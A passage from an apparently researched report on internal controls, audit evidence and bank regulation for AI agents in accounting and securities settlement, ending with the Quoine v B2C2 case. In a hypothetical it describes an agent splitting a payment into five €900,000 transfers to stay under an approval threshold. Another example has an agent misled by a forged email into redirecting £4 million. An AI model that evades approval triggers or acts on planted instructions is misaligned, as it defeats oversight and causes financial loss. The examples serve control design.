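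The second example is too lenient when the person redoes only a sample. Suppose she rematches 25 of 5,000 entries and finds no mistakes. The company still relies on the AI for the other 4,975, in the ordinary sense that it depends on the output without repeating the work. Her sample is evidence about those entries, but the strength of that evidence depends on the sample's size, and the definition sets no minimum. A company could therefore move a control into the category with lighter evidence requirements by checking only a few items.

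### Automatic posting with a confidence threshold

In another of the guidance's examples, a reconciliation agent may post an entry without human approval if its confidence in the match exceeds a threshold the company has validated and the entry doesn't trigger a policy exception. All other entries go to a queue, with enough context for a person to review them.

To validate a threshold, a company can run the agent on old items for which accountants have already established the right match. Suppose the agent was wrong on 0.1% of items that it scored above 95 out of 100, and on 2% of those it scored between 90 and 95. The company sets the threshold at 95. The next month brings 10,000 items:

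| Confidence score | Items | Posted automatically | Sent to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 9,000 | 8,800 | 200 with a policy exception |
| 90 to 95 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Below 90 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

At these error rates, about nine of the 8,800 automatic postings are wrong. The 1,200 items in the queue delay the month-end close, so a manager proposes lowering the threshold to 90. If none of the 700 items in the middle band triggers a policy exception, the queue shrinks to 500 and about 14 more errors reach the ledger. The newly admitted items are wrong 20 times as often as the rest, but the error rate across all automatic postings would rise only from 0.10% to 0.24%, which looks harmless.

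Emett and colleagues require several people to approve any change to the threshold, with logged evidence. They also warn of "threshold creep", in which repeated adjustments lead a company to automate too much. The person who would benefit from a shorter queue should not be able to approve a threshold change alone, just as Citigroup's traders should not have been able to raise their own limits.

After a change, the company has to sample the results. A random sample of 60 from all 9,500 automatic postings would include only about four or five of the 700 in the new band, so the reviewer should draw most of the sample from that band. The company has to keep monitoring the agent after this check, because the model's behaviour can change even if the threshold stays the same.

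A confidence threshold cannot stop an error to which the model assigns high confidence, or one that produces no entry. The guidance describes an AI process that recorded expected costs based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process failed to record the monthly cost, so there was no entry to score. Accountants caught the omission when they compared actual and expected figures at month-end. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller, its head of accounting, review the process at each close.

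### Why auditors can test fixed rules so lightly

Suppose conventional software blocks any invoice that exceeds its purchase order by more than 1%. An auditor could enter one invoice that is 0.5% over, one that is 1.5% over and one with no purchase order. If the software handles all three correctly, the auditor has good reason to expect the same treatment for the other 200,000 invoices that year.

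This inference holds only if the software gives the same output for the same input, the test invoices cover the different paths through the rule, and the program stays the same all year. Because of the last condition, auditors examine IT general controls, which cover who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor needs more evidence for a riskier control, and an automated control generally carries less risk if the IT general controls are effective. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a transaction from start to finish, can sometimes provide enough evidence. The standard does not require a set number of tests or make one test sufficient in every case.

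In later years, the auditor may use "benchmarking", which means relying on the last test's result instead of repeating the test. The auditor can do this if the IT general controls still work and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since that test. The auditor also has to consider the data that the program uses, since a correctly programmed interest calculation gives the wrong answer if somebody has altered the table of rates.

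Even for fixed rules, an inference from one test is only as strong as the evidence that the same program runs everywhere. On the morning of Knight Capital's $460 million loss, seven of its eight servers had the new code, so a test order sent to one of those seven would probably have passed.

### What changes with generative AI

Generative AI weakens all three conditions. Its output can vary even for the same invoice, suppliers word and lay out their invoices differently, and an auditor cannot list the paths through a language model as she can for a 1% rule. A correct answer on one invoice is therefore limited evidence that the next will be handled correctly.

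The program may also change without the company's involvement. According to the PCAOB standard, benchmarking can work especially well for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. But when an AI model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can change it even though customers cannot. In one of COSO's examples, a vendor's update made a system worse at reading scanned contracts. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the company went back to the earlier version within 24 hours.

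A company can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed model version and testing each new version before use. It also has to control the changes it makes to the system itself. Emett and colleagues treat prompts, model settings and the document collections a model searches as parts of the system that need access limits and approval for changes. A clerk who adds a sentence to a prompt may change how the system handles every later invoice.

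Auditors can still use the old approach for fixed-rule software around the model. If a program sends every item with a score of 95 or less to the queue, an auditor can confirm that the rule works by testing scores of 94.9, 95 and 95.1. The auditor needs a sample of items that scored above 95 to check whether the model is nearly always right about them.

The PCAOB standard ranks redoing a control as stronger evidence than inspecting documents, watching staff or asking questions. To check whether an AI model's answer is right, an auditor has to work it out from the invoice and the contract, because running the model again shows only whether it repeats its answer.

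### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the AI system gets an unknown share *p* of its postings wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the 95% upper bound on the error rate, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 25 tests, this gives about 11.3%. A system with that error rate would still pass all 25 tests one time in 20, so passing them does not confidently rule out that rate. The figure is not an estimate of the system's likely error rate.

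| Tests with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors at that rate in 10,000 postings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

For large samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tests, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many tests. One error in 60 tests raises the bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

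A single test provides little statistical evidence, as the first row shows. One test of a fixed rule can be convincing because the auditor also knows that the same instructions will run every time. If she doesn't know that, her only evidence is the sample.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the postings the company wants to assess, and that each posting has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Sixty invoices from one supplier may share a layout and amount to little more than one test of how the model reads it. Running one invoice 60 times also doesn't replace testing 60 different invoices.

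The tester must also recognise every error. If she notices only 80% of them, the bound for 60 clean tests rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%, and the experiments on checking automated work suggest that she will miss some. Finally, the system must stay the same. After a vendor's update, the old sample describes a model that the company no longer uses, and running 3,000 new tests at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

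Not every AI control needs 3,000 tests. Audit standards address material misstatements, and a 5% error rate in classifying $40 bank fees may be immaterial. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations, and auditors must examine the important figures directly, however good the controls seem. The same arithmetic applies to people, so an accountant with 25 correct reviews might still be wrong 11% of the time.

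But the bound limits the number of errors, not their size. A company could be wrong on one posting in 1,000 and still misstate its accounts badly if that posting is for $40 million. The largest items still need individual checks.

Emett and colleagues suggest that the idea of a "control failure" may have to change for systems whose output varies. They expect companies to set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and bias, instead of relying on a single pass-or-fail result. Auditors already accept some deviations, so this is a smaller change than it may seem. The danger is that a company will choose its tolerance after seeing the results. A maximum error rate of 1% is a meaningful limit only if the company fixes it in advance and tests enough items to tell 1% from 5%.

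### Five ways to validate the output

The guidance lists five methods that companies can combine. Amie Thuener of Alphabet had presented the same five at a conference in December 2025, according to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025). FEI Daily's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework by corporate controllers and accounting executives that includes all of them except third-party validation. The list therefore reflects the views of advisers and of companies that use these systems. None of the three publications gives measured detection rates for the methods, so the comparison below is based on how each method works.

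| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Wrong judgements that the source documents reveal | Rare errors, and confident ones if people review only exceptions |
| Performance testing on items with known answers | Repeated errors on familiar items, and damage from an update | Errors on new kinds of items |
| Multi-model validation | Random misreadings and one model's peculiarities | Errors that the models share |
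| Data analytics monitoring | Sudden changes, unusual amounts and missing regular entries | Errors that have been present from the start |
| Third-party validation | Flaws in the design or tests that the company overlooked | Problems that arise after the review |

Monitoring would probably not flag the hosting bill that a model put in the wrong account every month for a year, because the amount and the account never changed. A performance test would catch the error only if somebody had classified the test bills independently. If the company took its "correct" answers from the ledger, the test would mark the error as right. A person who opened the bill and knew the accounting policy could find the error.

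Performance tests are most useful after an update, since a company can run 3,000 old invoices through the new version overnight and compare the answers automatically. They become less useful if staff keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes, because the old invoices are then no longer a fair sample of the invoices the model will process next. The company then needs a second set that staff haven't used to adjust the prompt.

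A second model, like a second reviewer, helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. Two models that read the same expired fee agreement could calculate the same wrong commission. Emett and colleagues also allow a comparison with a fixed-rule calculation. This is better for arithmetic because the calculation does not share the model's weaknesses.

Monitoring figures can be ambiguous. Deloitte recommends tracking how often people override the AI's output, among other measures. A fall in overrides from 4% to 1% could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking, and the company would have to recheck a sample of outputs to find out which.

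Companies already use a form of outside validation when they obtain reports on their service providers' controls. Under the PCAOB standard, a report that only describes those controls is not evidence that they work. If a report includes tests but covers a period that ended well before the company's year-end, the auditor has to consider what has changed since. Auditors should ask the same questions about a certificate for an AI model that the vendor has since updated.

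### Proportionate review or more automation

Emett and colleagues want human checking to be proportionate to the risk. Where the consequences are significant, they suggest separating the AI's assistance from the authoritative decision. KPMG expects companies to move gradually from heavy human review towards "more automated and AI-centric controls" as confidence in the models grows.

The two positions are compatible if "confidence" means measured accuracy. People miss rare errors and sometimes change correct answers, so reviewing every item from a very accurate system can do more harm than good. Automation can also check more than people could. KPMG reports Thuener's example of AI agents that examine all employee expense reports, where people had examined small samples.

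If confidence means only that nothing seems to have gone wrong, the shift could repeat the mistake participants made in the complacency experiments. A better rule is to compare the cost of a review with the expected loss calculated from the sampling bound. Suppose a review takes two minutes, costs $2, always catches an error, and prevents the loss of the whole amount. After 3,000 clean tests, the error rate is unlikely to exceed 0.1%. At that rate, the expected loss from leaving a $40 fee unreviewed is 4 cents, so the review isn't worth its cost. For a $48,000 invoice, the expected loss could be as high as $48, so the review is worth keeping. After only 60 clean tests, the expected loss on the $40 fee could be about $2, roughly the cost of the review.

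Emett and colleagues note that monitoring systems need monitoring themselves, and recommend testing them against past cases. When AI takes over checks from people, some people therefore still have to work from the original documents, even if they see far fewer items.

KPMG warns that a problem serious enough to require changing the AI or the controls around it may also be a control deficiency, so the company has to assess the problem as well as fix it. For example, if an accountant rewrites a prompt because the model was recording customers' deposits as sales, she should also ask how many earlier entries were wrong and why nobody noticed them.

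### What US regulators have said

The SEC has so far preferred reminders to new rules. In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance and pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He also asked whether managers know which of their service providers use AI, and how often they update their risk assessments when employees at every level can build their own tools. An executive who doesn't know the answers has a weak basis for signing a section 302 certification.

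The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a more formal statement on 3 December 2026. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) explains that the SEC now uses this term in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The term does not describe how capable the systems are.

Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports that the SEC's statement confirms that existing laws and control frameworks still apply, and that management cannot transfer responsibility for the financial statements to a technology supplier. According to the SEC, companies mostly use AI for accounting research and document review, but some have begun using it to close the books and in internal controls. The statement also warns that opaque AI systems carry different risks from traditional IT.

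The PCAOB's paragraphs on testing controls do not mention AI. In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member giving personal views said the organisation had been lagging behind changes in auditing. The member also described audit firms that use AI to examine every journal entry instead of a sample. This removes the risk that an error falls outside the sample, but only for errors the AI can recognise.

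In June 2026, the PCAOB set up a process for audit firms to consult it and get faster, more consistent guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). Its chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's five sponsors, published a more detailed guide for auditors. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the guide advises auditors to establish early in an audit how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business, and to distinguish AI from standard automation when they assess risk. Deloitte similarly advises managers to agree with their auditors early on what evidence will be enough. For an AI control, that means agreeing on the sample size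 and acceptable error rate before the year's entries are in the ledger, while the company can still keep the prompts, model versions and documents that the auditor will need.

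## Bank supervisors' rules and the responsibility of named managers

An auditor tests whether a company's controls over its accounts work, while bank supervisors look at the whole business and can intervene before anything goes wrong. They can advise a bank on testing a system before its first use, ask which manager is responsible for it and, in some countries, fine that manager personally. None of the binding rules below was written for AI agents that settle trades or correct payments, so supervisors have to apply older duties to these agents.

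### The US guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, which became American banks' main guidance on testing statistical models. On 17 April 2026, those agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents that the agency withdrew the same day, including a booklet from its examiners' handbook and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

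Model risk is the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, then compares its predictions with what happens. If a trained model gives each of 1,000 trades a 5% chance of failing to settle, about 50 should fail. If 120 do, the bank should adjust the model or stop relying on it. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", a critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

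The SR 26-2 guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to a missing validation would therefore have to show that the omission was unsafe, which is easier after a loss than before it. One advantage of this softer approach is that a bank can spend its testing budget on the models that matter instead of testing minor ones just as thoroughly. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

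SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents altogether, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In a settlement department, the result looks like this:

| Tool | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rule engine that matches trades | Excluded |
| Trained model that predicts failed settlements | Covered |
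| Language model that drafts an explanation of a mismatch | Excluded |
| Agent that corrects payment details | Excluded |

The only covered tool in the table changes no records. A system that assigns points to suspicious transactions, like the one Merrill Lynch relied on, may or may not be covered, depending on whether its designers used statistics to set the points.

The rest of banking supervision still applies to agents. The Federal Reserve letter says that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the letter does not cover. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices, and their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers applies whatever the supplier sells. A bank may also choose to test an agent by the methods in SR 26-2. A good test would be to compare the agent's proposed corrections with the amounts both parties finally agreed on. Validation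 before first use is less reassuring, because the vendor may change the model the following month.

The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative AI and agents. Such a request collects comments and creates no duties. Until the agencies issue guidance, a bank and its examiner can disagree in good faith about how much testing an agent needs, with no agreed text to refer to.

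### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. It published draft practices for AI in finance on 10 June 2026 and a final version on 15 October. Both versions contain 12 practices, and in both the FSB asks banks to directly address AI agents, which the American guidance leaves out.

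Under the FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), firms should record who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life. The staff who monitor the system after launch should not be the ones who designed it. Other AI systems may do some of the monitoring, but the firm and its people remain accountable. The final version keeps this emphasis. InfoCom's Greek report on the final version, *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), describes a chain of clear roles that starts with the board and senior management.

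*Triggers for human approval.* The draft suggested requiring approval for agents' high-risk actions and for steps outside their original task. For payments, it suggested one or two human approvals above a certain value and no direct agent access to payment systems. The FSB strengthened this part after consultation. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and more intensive oversight will be "critical" in higher-risk uses.

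A trigger based only on the value of each payment is easy to get around, even without dishonest intent. Suppose a bank requires approval above €1 million and an agent has to pay a supplier €4.5 million. If past records show that smaller payments go through faster, the agent may propose five payments of €900,000, and no person would review any of them. The Citigroup basket got past a per-order limit in much the same way. A bank should also check the total sent to each recipient in a day. Some actions should need approval at any value, such as a change of bank details or of the tolerance used for matching.

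The draft also tells firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything, which is sensible over a long enough period. If an agent is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who checks 400 a day will have no errors to find on about two days in three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%), so a day without corrections is normal. Over 20 working days she would review 8,000 proposals, about eight of them wrong. If she catches 70% of errors, the chance that she finds none all month is about 0.4%. A month without corrections therefore suggests either that she isn't checking or that the agent is more accurate than the bank believes. The bank could plant errors to find out which.

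The FSB draft suggested adapting personnel controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees", but the final version drops the idea. Firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals unexpectedly, CNA reports. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts.

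Comparing AI agents to employees has some practical use. An agent with its own login, a supervisor and limited access is easier to trace than one that shares a clerk's password, and BNY organises its "digital employees" this way. But many personnel controls work because people want to keep their jobs or fear a penalty, and a bank cannot discipline an agent in that sense. The comparison also makes duties look more separate than they are, since the agent that prepares a payment and the one that approves it may run on the same model. And calling an agent an "employee" suggests that it could share the blame, which remains entirely with the bank and its staff.

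Banks had a different concern about the draft. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the American Bankers Association and associations of German and Spanish banks among the respondents. The Global Financial Markets Association, GFMA (2026), broadly agreed with the practices but objected that they, or the case studies that illustrate them, might become prescriptive. The FSB had already said it did not intend this. Firms still have reason to worry, because supervisors also read these documents. The law firm Skadden expects the documents to influence supervisory practice (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

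The objection is persuasive for the case studies. In one, large international banks keep an inventory of all their AI systems in dedicated software, while banks with fewer systems use spreadsheets. An examiner who treated the large banks' practice as the standard would make a bank with three agents pay for software it does not need. The objection is less persuasive for approval triggers. Each bank can choose its own triggers, but it should have to write them down before the agent starts work, so that a supervisor can later check whether the bank followed them.

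### One lost payment under the UK Senior Managers regime

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, goes further than asking a firm to record who is responsible. A regulator must approve anyone who takes one of the top jobs, and a formal statement sets out that person's responsibilities. At a large bank, one of these jobs covers internal operations and technology. The person in that job would normally be responsible for an AI agent in the settlement department, even if she has never seen it work.

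Suppose a UK bank owes another firm £4 million for a purchase of shares. An agent reads a forged email and proposes a new destination account. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each proposal approves it, the money leaves and the fraudsters empty the account. To penalise the head of operations under what the law calls the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to establish all of the following:

- The bank broke a regulatory requirement, for example the requirement to have adequate controls.
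- She was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The loss alone proves none of these. A bank with good controls can still lose a payment, in which case there may be no breach to answer for. The regulator also has to prove its case. Parliament first passed a rule that would have required a manager to show that her steps were reasonable, but replaced it in 2016.

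Most disputes would concern the last condition. The test is what a competent manager in the same job would have done with what she knew, or should have found out, at the time. If the head of operations approved the agent after a vendor's demonstration, never asked how many wrong proposals the reviewers caught, and cut the review time to 30 seconds when volumes rose, she would have little defence. If she had instead planted errors to measure how many the reviewers caught, required a telephone call to the recipient before any change of account, and checked each month that staff made the calls, she would probably have taken reasonable steps, even if one reviewer skipped this call and the bank lost the same £4 million.

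A manager can delegate the checking, but she has to choose a suitable person and supervise the work. If she delegates to an experienced deputy, she can rely partly on the deputy's record and can question the deputy about a doubtful decision. An AI agent's record may belong to an earlier version of the model, and its account of why it acted is generated text that may not give the real reason. To delegate reasonably to an agent, the manager therefore has to rely much more on testing it and checking samples of its work.

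The regulators have applied the "reasonable steps" standard to technology, though in a case about conventional software rather than AI. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system run by SABIS, part of the group headed by TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. Many customers could not reach their accounts or make payments. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised SABIS adequately, and that he should have obtained better assurance that SABIS was ready.

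Abarca did not have to understand every line of the software to ask for that evidence or to advise the board to wait for it. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who accepts a vendor's statement that an AI agent is accurate. But the bank's owner also owned the supplier, which may have limited how freely any of the bank's executives could challenge it.

The threat of a fine may not make anyone check more carefully. In the simulator experiments, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, although it helped students. But senior managers rarely check payments themselves. They decide how many reviewers there are, how much time reviewers have, and which payments the agent may handle. A personal duty could plausibly influence those decisions, even if it doesn't make a tired reviewer more attentive.

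### Parliament's criticism and the FCA's reply

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to explain how existing rules apply and how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

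The FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice rather than new rules. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it promised the examples in March, surveyed the industry in the spring, and published 20 short case studies on 19 October. The FCA's material covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, so a bank cannot disclaim responsibility for an agent that arrived with an update to its accounting software.

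Some of the firms in the FCA's review introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that staff had no clear way to escalate risks or challenge a decision, and that adding the governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. In the lost-payment example, a reviewer who noticed forged emails in March would have had nobody to tell, and the head of operations could truthfully say in June that she had never heard of them. That would be a poor defence if she should have set up a way for staff to report them.

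On the committee's question about senior managers, the FCA considers it good practice for them to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek information and expertise where they need it. This confirms that a manager cannot plead ignorance of the technology, but it largely repeats the legal test. The head of operations still cannot tell from it whether sampling 60 proposals a month is enough or whether she needs 3,000. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) concludes more firmly that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors.

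The FCA's preference for examples is defensible, since a fixed sample size would be too small for some agents, wasteful for others, and soon out of date. But so far managers have had to infer the standard from enforcement cases over failures like TSB's. The FCA could reduce this uncertainty without a new rule by publishing a worked example that gives an agent's error rate, the share of errors its reviewers catch, and the checks the FCA would have considered reasonable.

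### Outsourced technology in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms, clearing houses and the depositories that settle securities trades. Article 5 makes a firm's management body, its board and top executives together, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Its members must approve and oversee the arrangements, provide the budget and keep their own knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

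Under Article 28, a firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations at all times, including when it buys technology from outside. A bank that uses a vendor's agent over the internet is normally buying a technology service covered by this rule. It therefore has to assess the vendor before signing and keep a register of such contracts. If the agent supports an important function, the bank also has to secure rights to inspect the vendor and a way to exit the arrangement. The bank must either create a role to monitor these contracts or assign their oversight to a senior manager. National authorities can penalise board members and other responsible individuals, subject to conditions in national law.

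A large AI company may refuse to negotiate with a small bank. DORA partly addresses this by letting EU authorities oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. If a vendor still refuses to provide enough information, the bank can test the agent more heavily, confine it to less important work or do without it. The FSB draft recommends the same steps in that order.

The EU's AI Act addresses the psychology of checking more directly. Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, and can override the output or stop the system. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

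Settlement systems appear to fall outside both articles. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has one of the uses listed in an annex. The financial uses on that list are assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Another entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but only for digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. EU law on critical entities lists financial market infrastructure as a separate sector. A bank will therefore have a specific duty concerning automation bias when it uses AI to score a household's loan application, but not when it uses AI to redirect a €1 million payment.

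The difference follows from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which a wrong payment between two banks rarely threatens directly. DORA's general duties do apply to the payment, and a bank could adopt the oversight articles voluntarily. The requirement for authority and support would probably help more than the awareness requirement, since warning students about omission errors did not significantly reduce them.

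### Blame without control

All of these regimes assume that somebody can fairly answer for the system. Two writers have given reasons for doubting it.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the traditional view that people are responsible for an action only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine normally meets this condition. But a machine that learns in use can come to act on rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that neither then has enough control to be justly blamed, and that there is no one else to blame.

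Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, described an almost opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a person close to an automated system but with little control over it can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts attributed largely to the operators. A light in the control room had shown that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

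Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be blamed, and Elish worries that the wrong person will be. For a settlement agent, Matthias's argument is weaker than it looks. The head of operations cannot predict how the agent will read tomorrow's email, but she can decide whether it may change a bank account, how much it may pay in a day and who has to call the recipient. She can make those decisions without understanding the model. She can therefore fairly answer for giving an unpredictable system too much power, just as a dog's owner can answer for leaving the gate open. Matthias's worry then applies only to harm that occurs even though everyone's arrangements were reasonable, and the bank can bear that loss without anyone being at fault.

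Elish's argument is harder to dismiss. In the £4 million example, the reviewer is the person nearest to the failure, and her name is on the approval. She had 30 seconds to decide and saw a summary written by the agent that the email had manipulated. The Senior Managers regime gives her some protection because it directs attention to the executive who set that time limit. But basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, apply to most bank staff too, and an employer may find it convenient to dismiss the reviewer and keep the procedure.

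The usual reply is that the bank can give the manager authority, information and time along with the duty. Figures can show whether it has. The hypothetical bank described earlier needed 333 reviewer-hours to check its agent's 10,000 proposals, but had a two-hour window. If the head of operations has 60 reviewers, they can work a total of 120 hours in that window, enough to review 3,600 proposals. She could not fulfil a duty to ensure "human review of every correction."

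A manager with authority over the procedure can decide for herself which proposals are reviewed. Suppose 400 of them change a destination account. Spending ten minutes on each, including a telephone call, takes 67 of the 120 available hours. In the remaining 53 hours, reviewers can check another 1,600 proposals, chosen by size and at random. The other 8,000 post without review. She can defend that decision if the random checks show that errors among those 8,000 are few and small.

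The manager also needs the authority to incur penalties for late settlement. If reviewers cannot confirm 50 of the account changes by the deadline, and each concerns €1 million of liquid shares, holding them for a day costs €5,000 at the EU's penalty rates. A manager who needs the trading desk's permission to spend that sum does not control the payments, even if her statement of responsibilities assigns them to her. She should also be able to switch the agent off without first proving that it is wrong. At Knight Capital, the router kept trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for a fault.

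Information is the hardest of the three to assign, because some of it belongs to the vendor. A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate and the agent's errors, but it depends on the vendor for notice of model changes. If the vendor won't promise that notice, the manager can still limit the agent to proposals that cannot move money.

Some named managers will control none of this. A board may make its head of operations the responsible manager but let the technology department choose the agent and the finance department set the number of reviewers. Elish's description would then fit her. The "reasonable steps" test gives her a partial defence, since a regulator must consider what someone in her position could have done. It also gives her a reason to put her requests in writing. If she asks for 40 more reviewers or a lower limit on the agent, and the board refuses both, the minutes will show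 that the board decided to run the system without them.

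## Courts and contracts: who bore the loss

A regulator can fine a manager for poor controls, but the fine does not compensate whoever lost the money. Contracts and civil courts determine who bears that loss. Two of the fullest judgments come from cases that did not involve generative AI. One concerned trades between fixed-rule programs, and the other concerned a loan payment that three people approved.

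### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers on it. Its program, Quoter, set the prices of those offers from other exchanges' data. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to exchange bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine received no error message because the notification was switched off.

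The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes the night of 19 April, when the existing orders on Quoine's platform had dwindled to a few. The platform used the remaining orders to work out whether customers could repay what they had borrowed. With so few left, it calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their ether loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

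That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program could not run without any orders, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the time, for 3,093 bitcoin.

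The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the account entries. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's user agreement described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk warning on its website that said it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this warning was not part of the agreement.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court may set the contract aside only if that party also acted unconscionably. These tests were difficult to apply because programs made the trades, and nobody on either side knew about them at the time.

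Four of the five judges examined the thinking of the programmer, Boonen. The programs followed fixed rules, so B2C2's price reflected what he had thought when he chose it. They also considered anything that he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trades. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had acted to exploit such a mistake.

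The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not thought about customers whose loans the platform might close automatically, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority accepted these findings. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term of the contract.

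B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, and the court left the amount of damages to be decided later. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades. Quoine's missed update had started the trouble, but Quoine was legally liable for the loss because it had broken its promise not to reverse trades. Unlike in the Horizon prosecutions, the court did not have to presume that the computers were working, since both sides agreed that the trading algorithms had operated as designed.

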